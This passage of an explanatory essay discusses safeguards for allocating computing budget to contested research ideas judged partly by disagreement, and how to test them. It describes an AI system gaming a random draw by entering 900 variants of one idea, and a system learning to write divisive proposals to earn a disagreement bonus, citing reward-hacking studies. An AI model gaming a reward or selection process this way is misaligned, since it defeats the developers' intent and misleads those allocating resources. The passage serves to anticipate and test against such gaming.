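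Reserving a share of the computing budget for contested ideas, say a tenth, limits the damage because provocation can't affect how the rest is spent. But if 10,000 proposals compete for ten reserved places and the most divisive ones win, nearly all the winners will have ratings split between 9s and 1s.

A random draw removes the competition to provoke the most disagreement, because a proposal that just meets the minimum for disagreement has the same chance as one that splits the experts completely. Human applicants can submit only a limited number of proposals, but an AI system could enter 900 versions of one idea among 1,000 entries and expect to win nine of the ten places. The developer would need to group similar proposals before the draw and give each group one chance.

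Developers could test these safeguards before relying on them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants a known bias in an AI judge and tracks whether training exploits it. A developer could instead simulate experts from two opposing schools, then train one system with a disagreement bonus and another without. If the system trained with the bonus wrote more proposals that took sides, but experts who didn't know which system wrote each proposal found them no better, that system would have learned to provoke. Retraining the reward model on new ratings might slow this, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining helps less than the one before.
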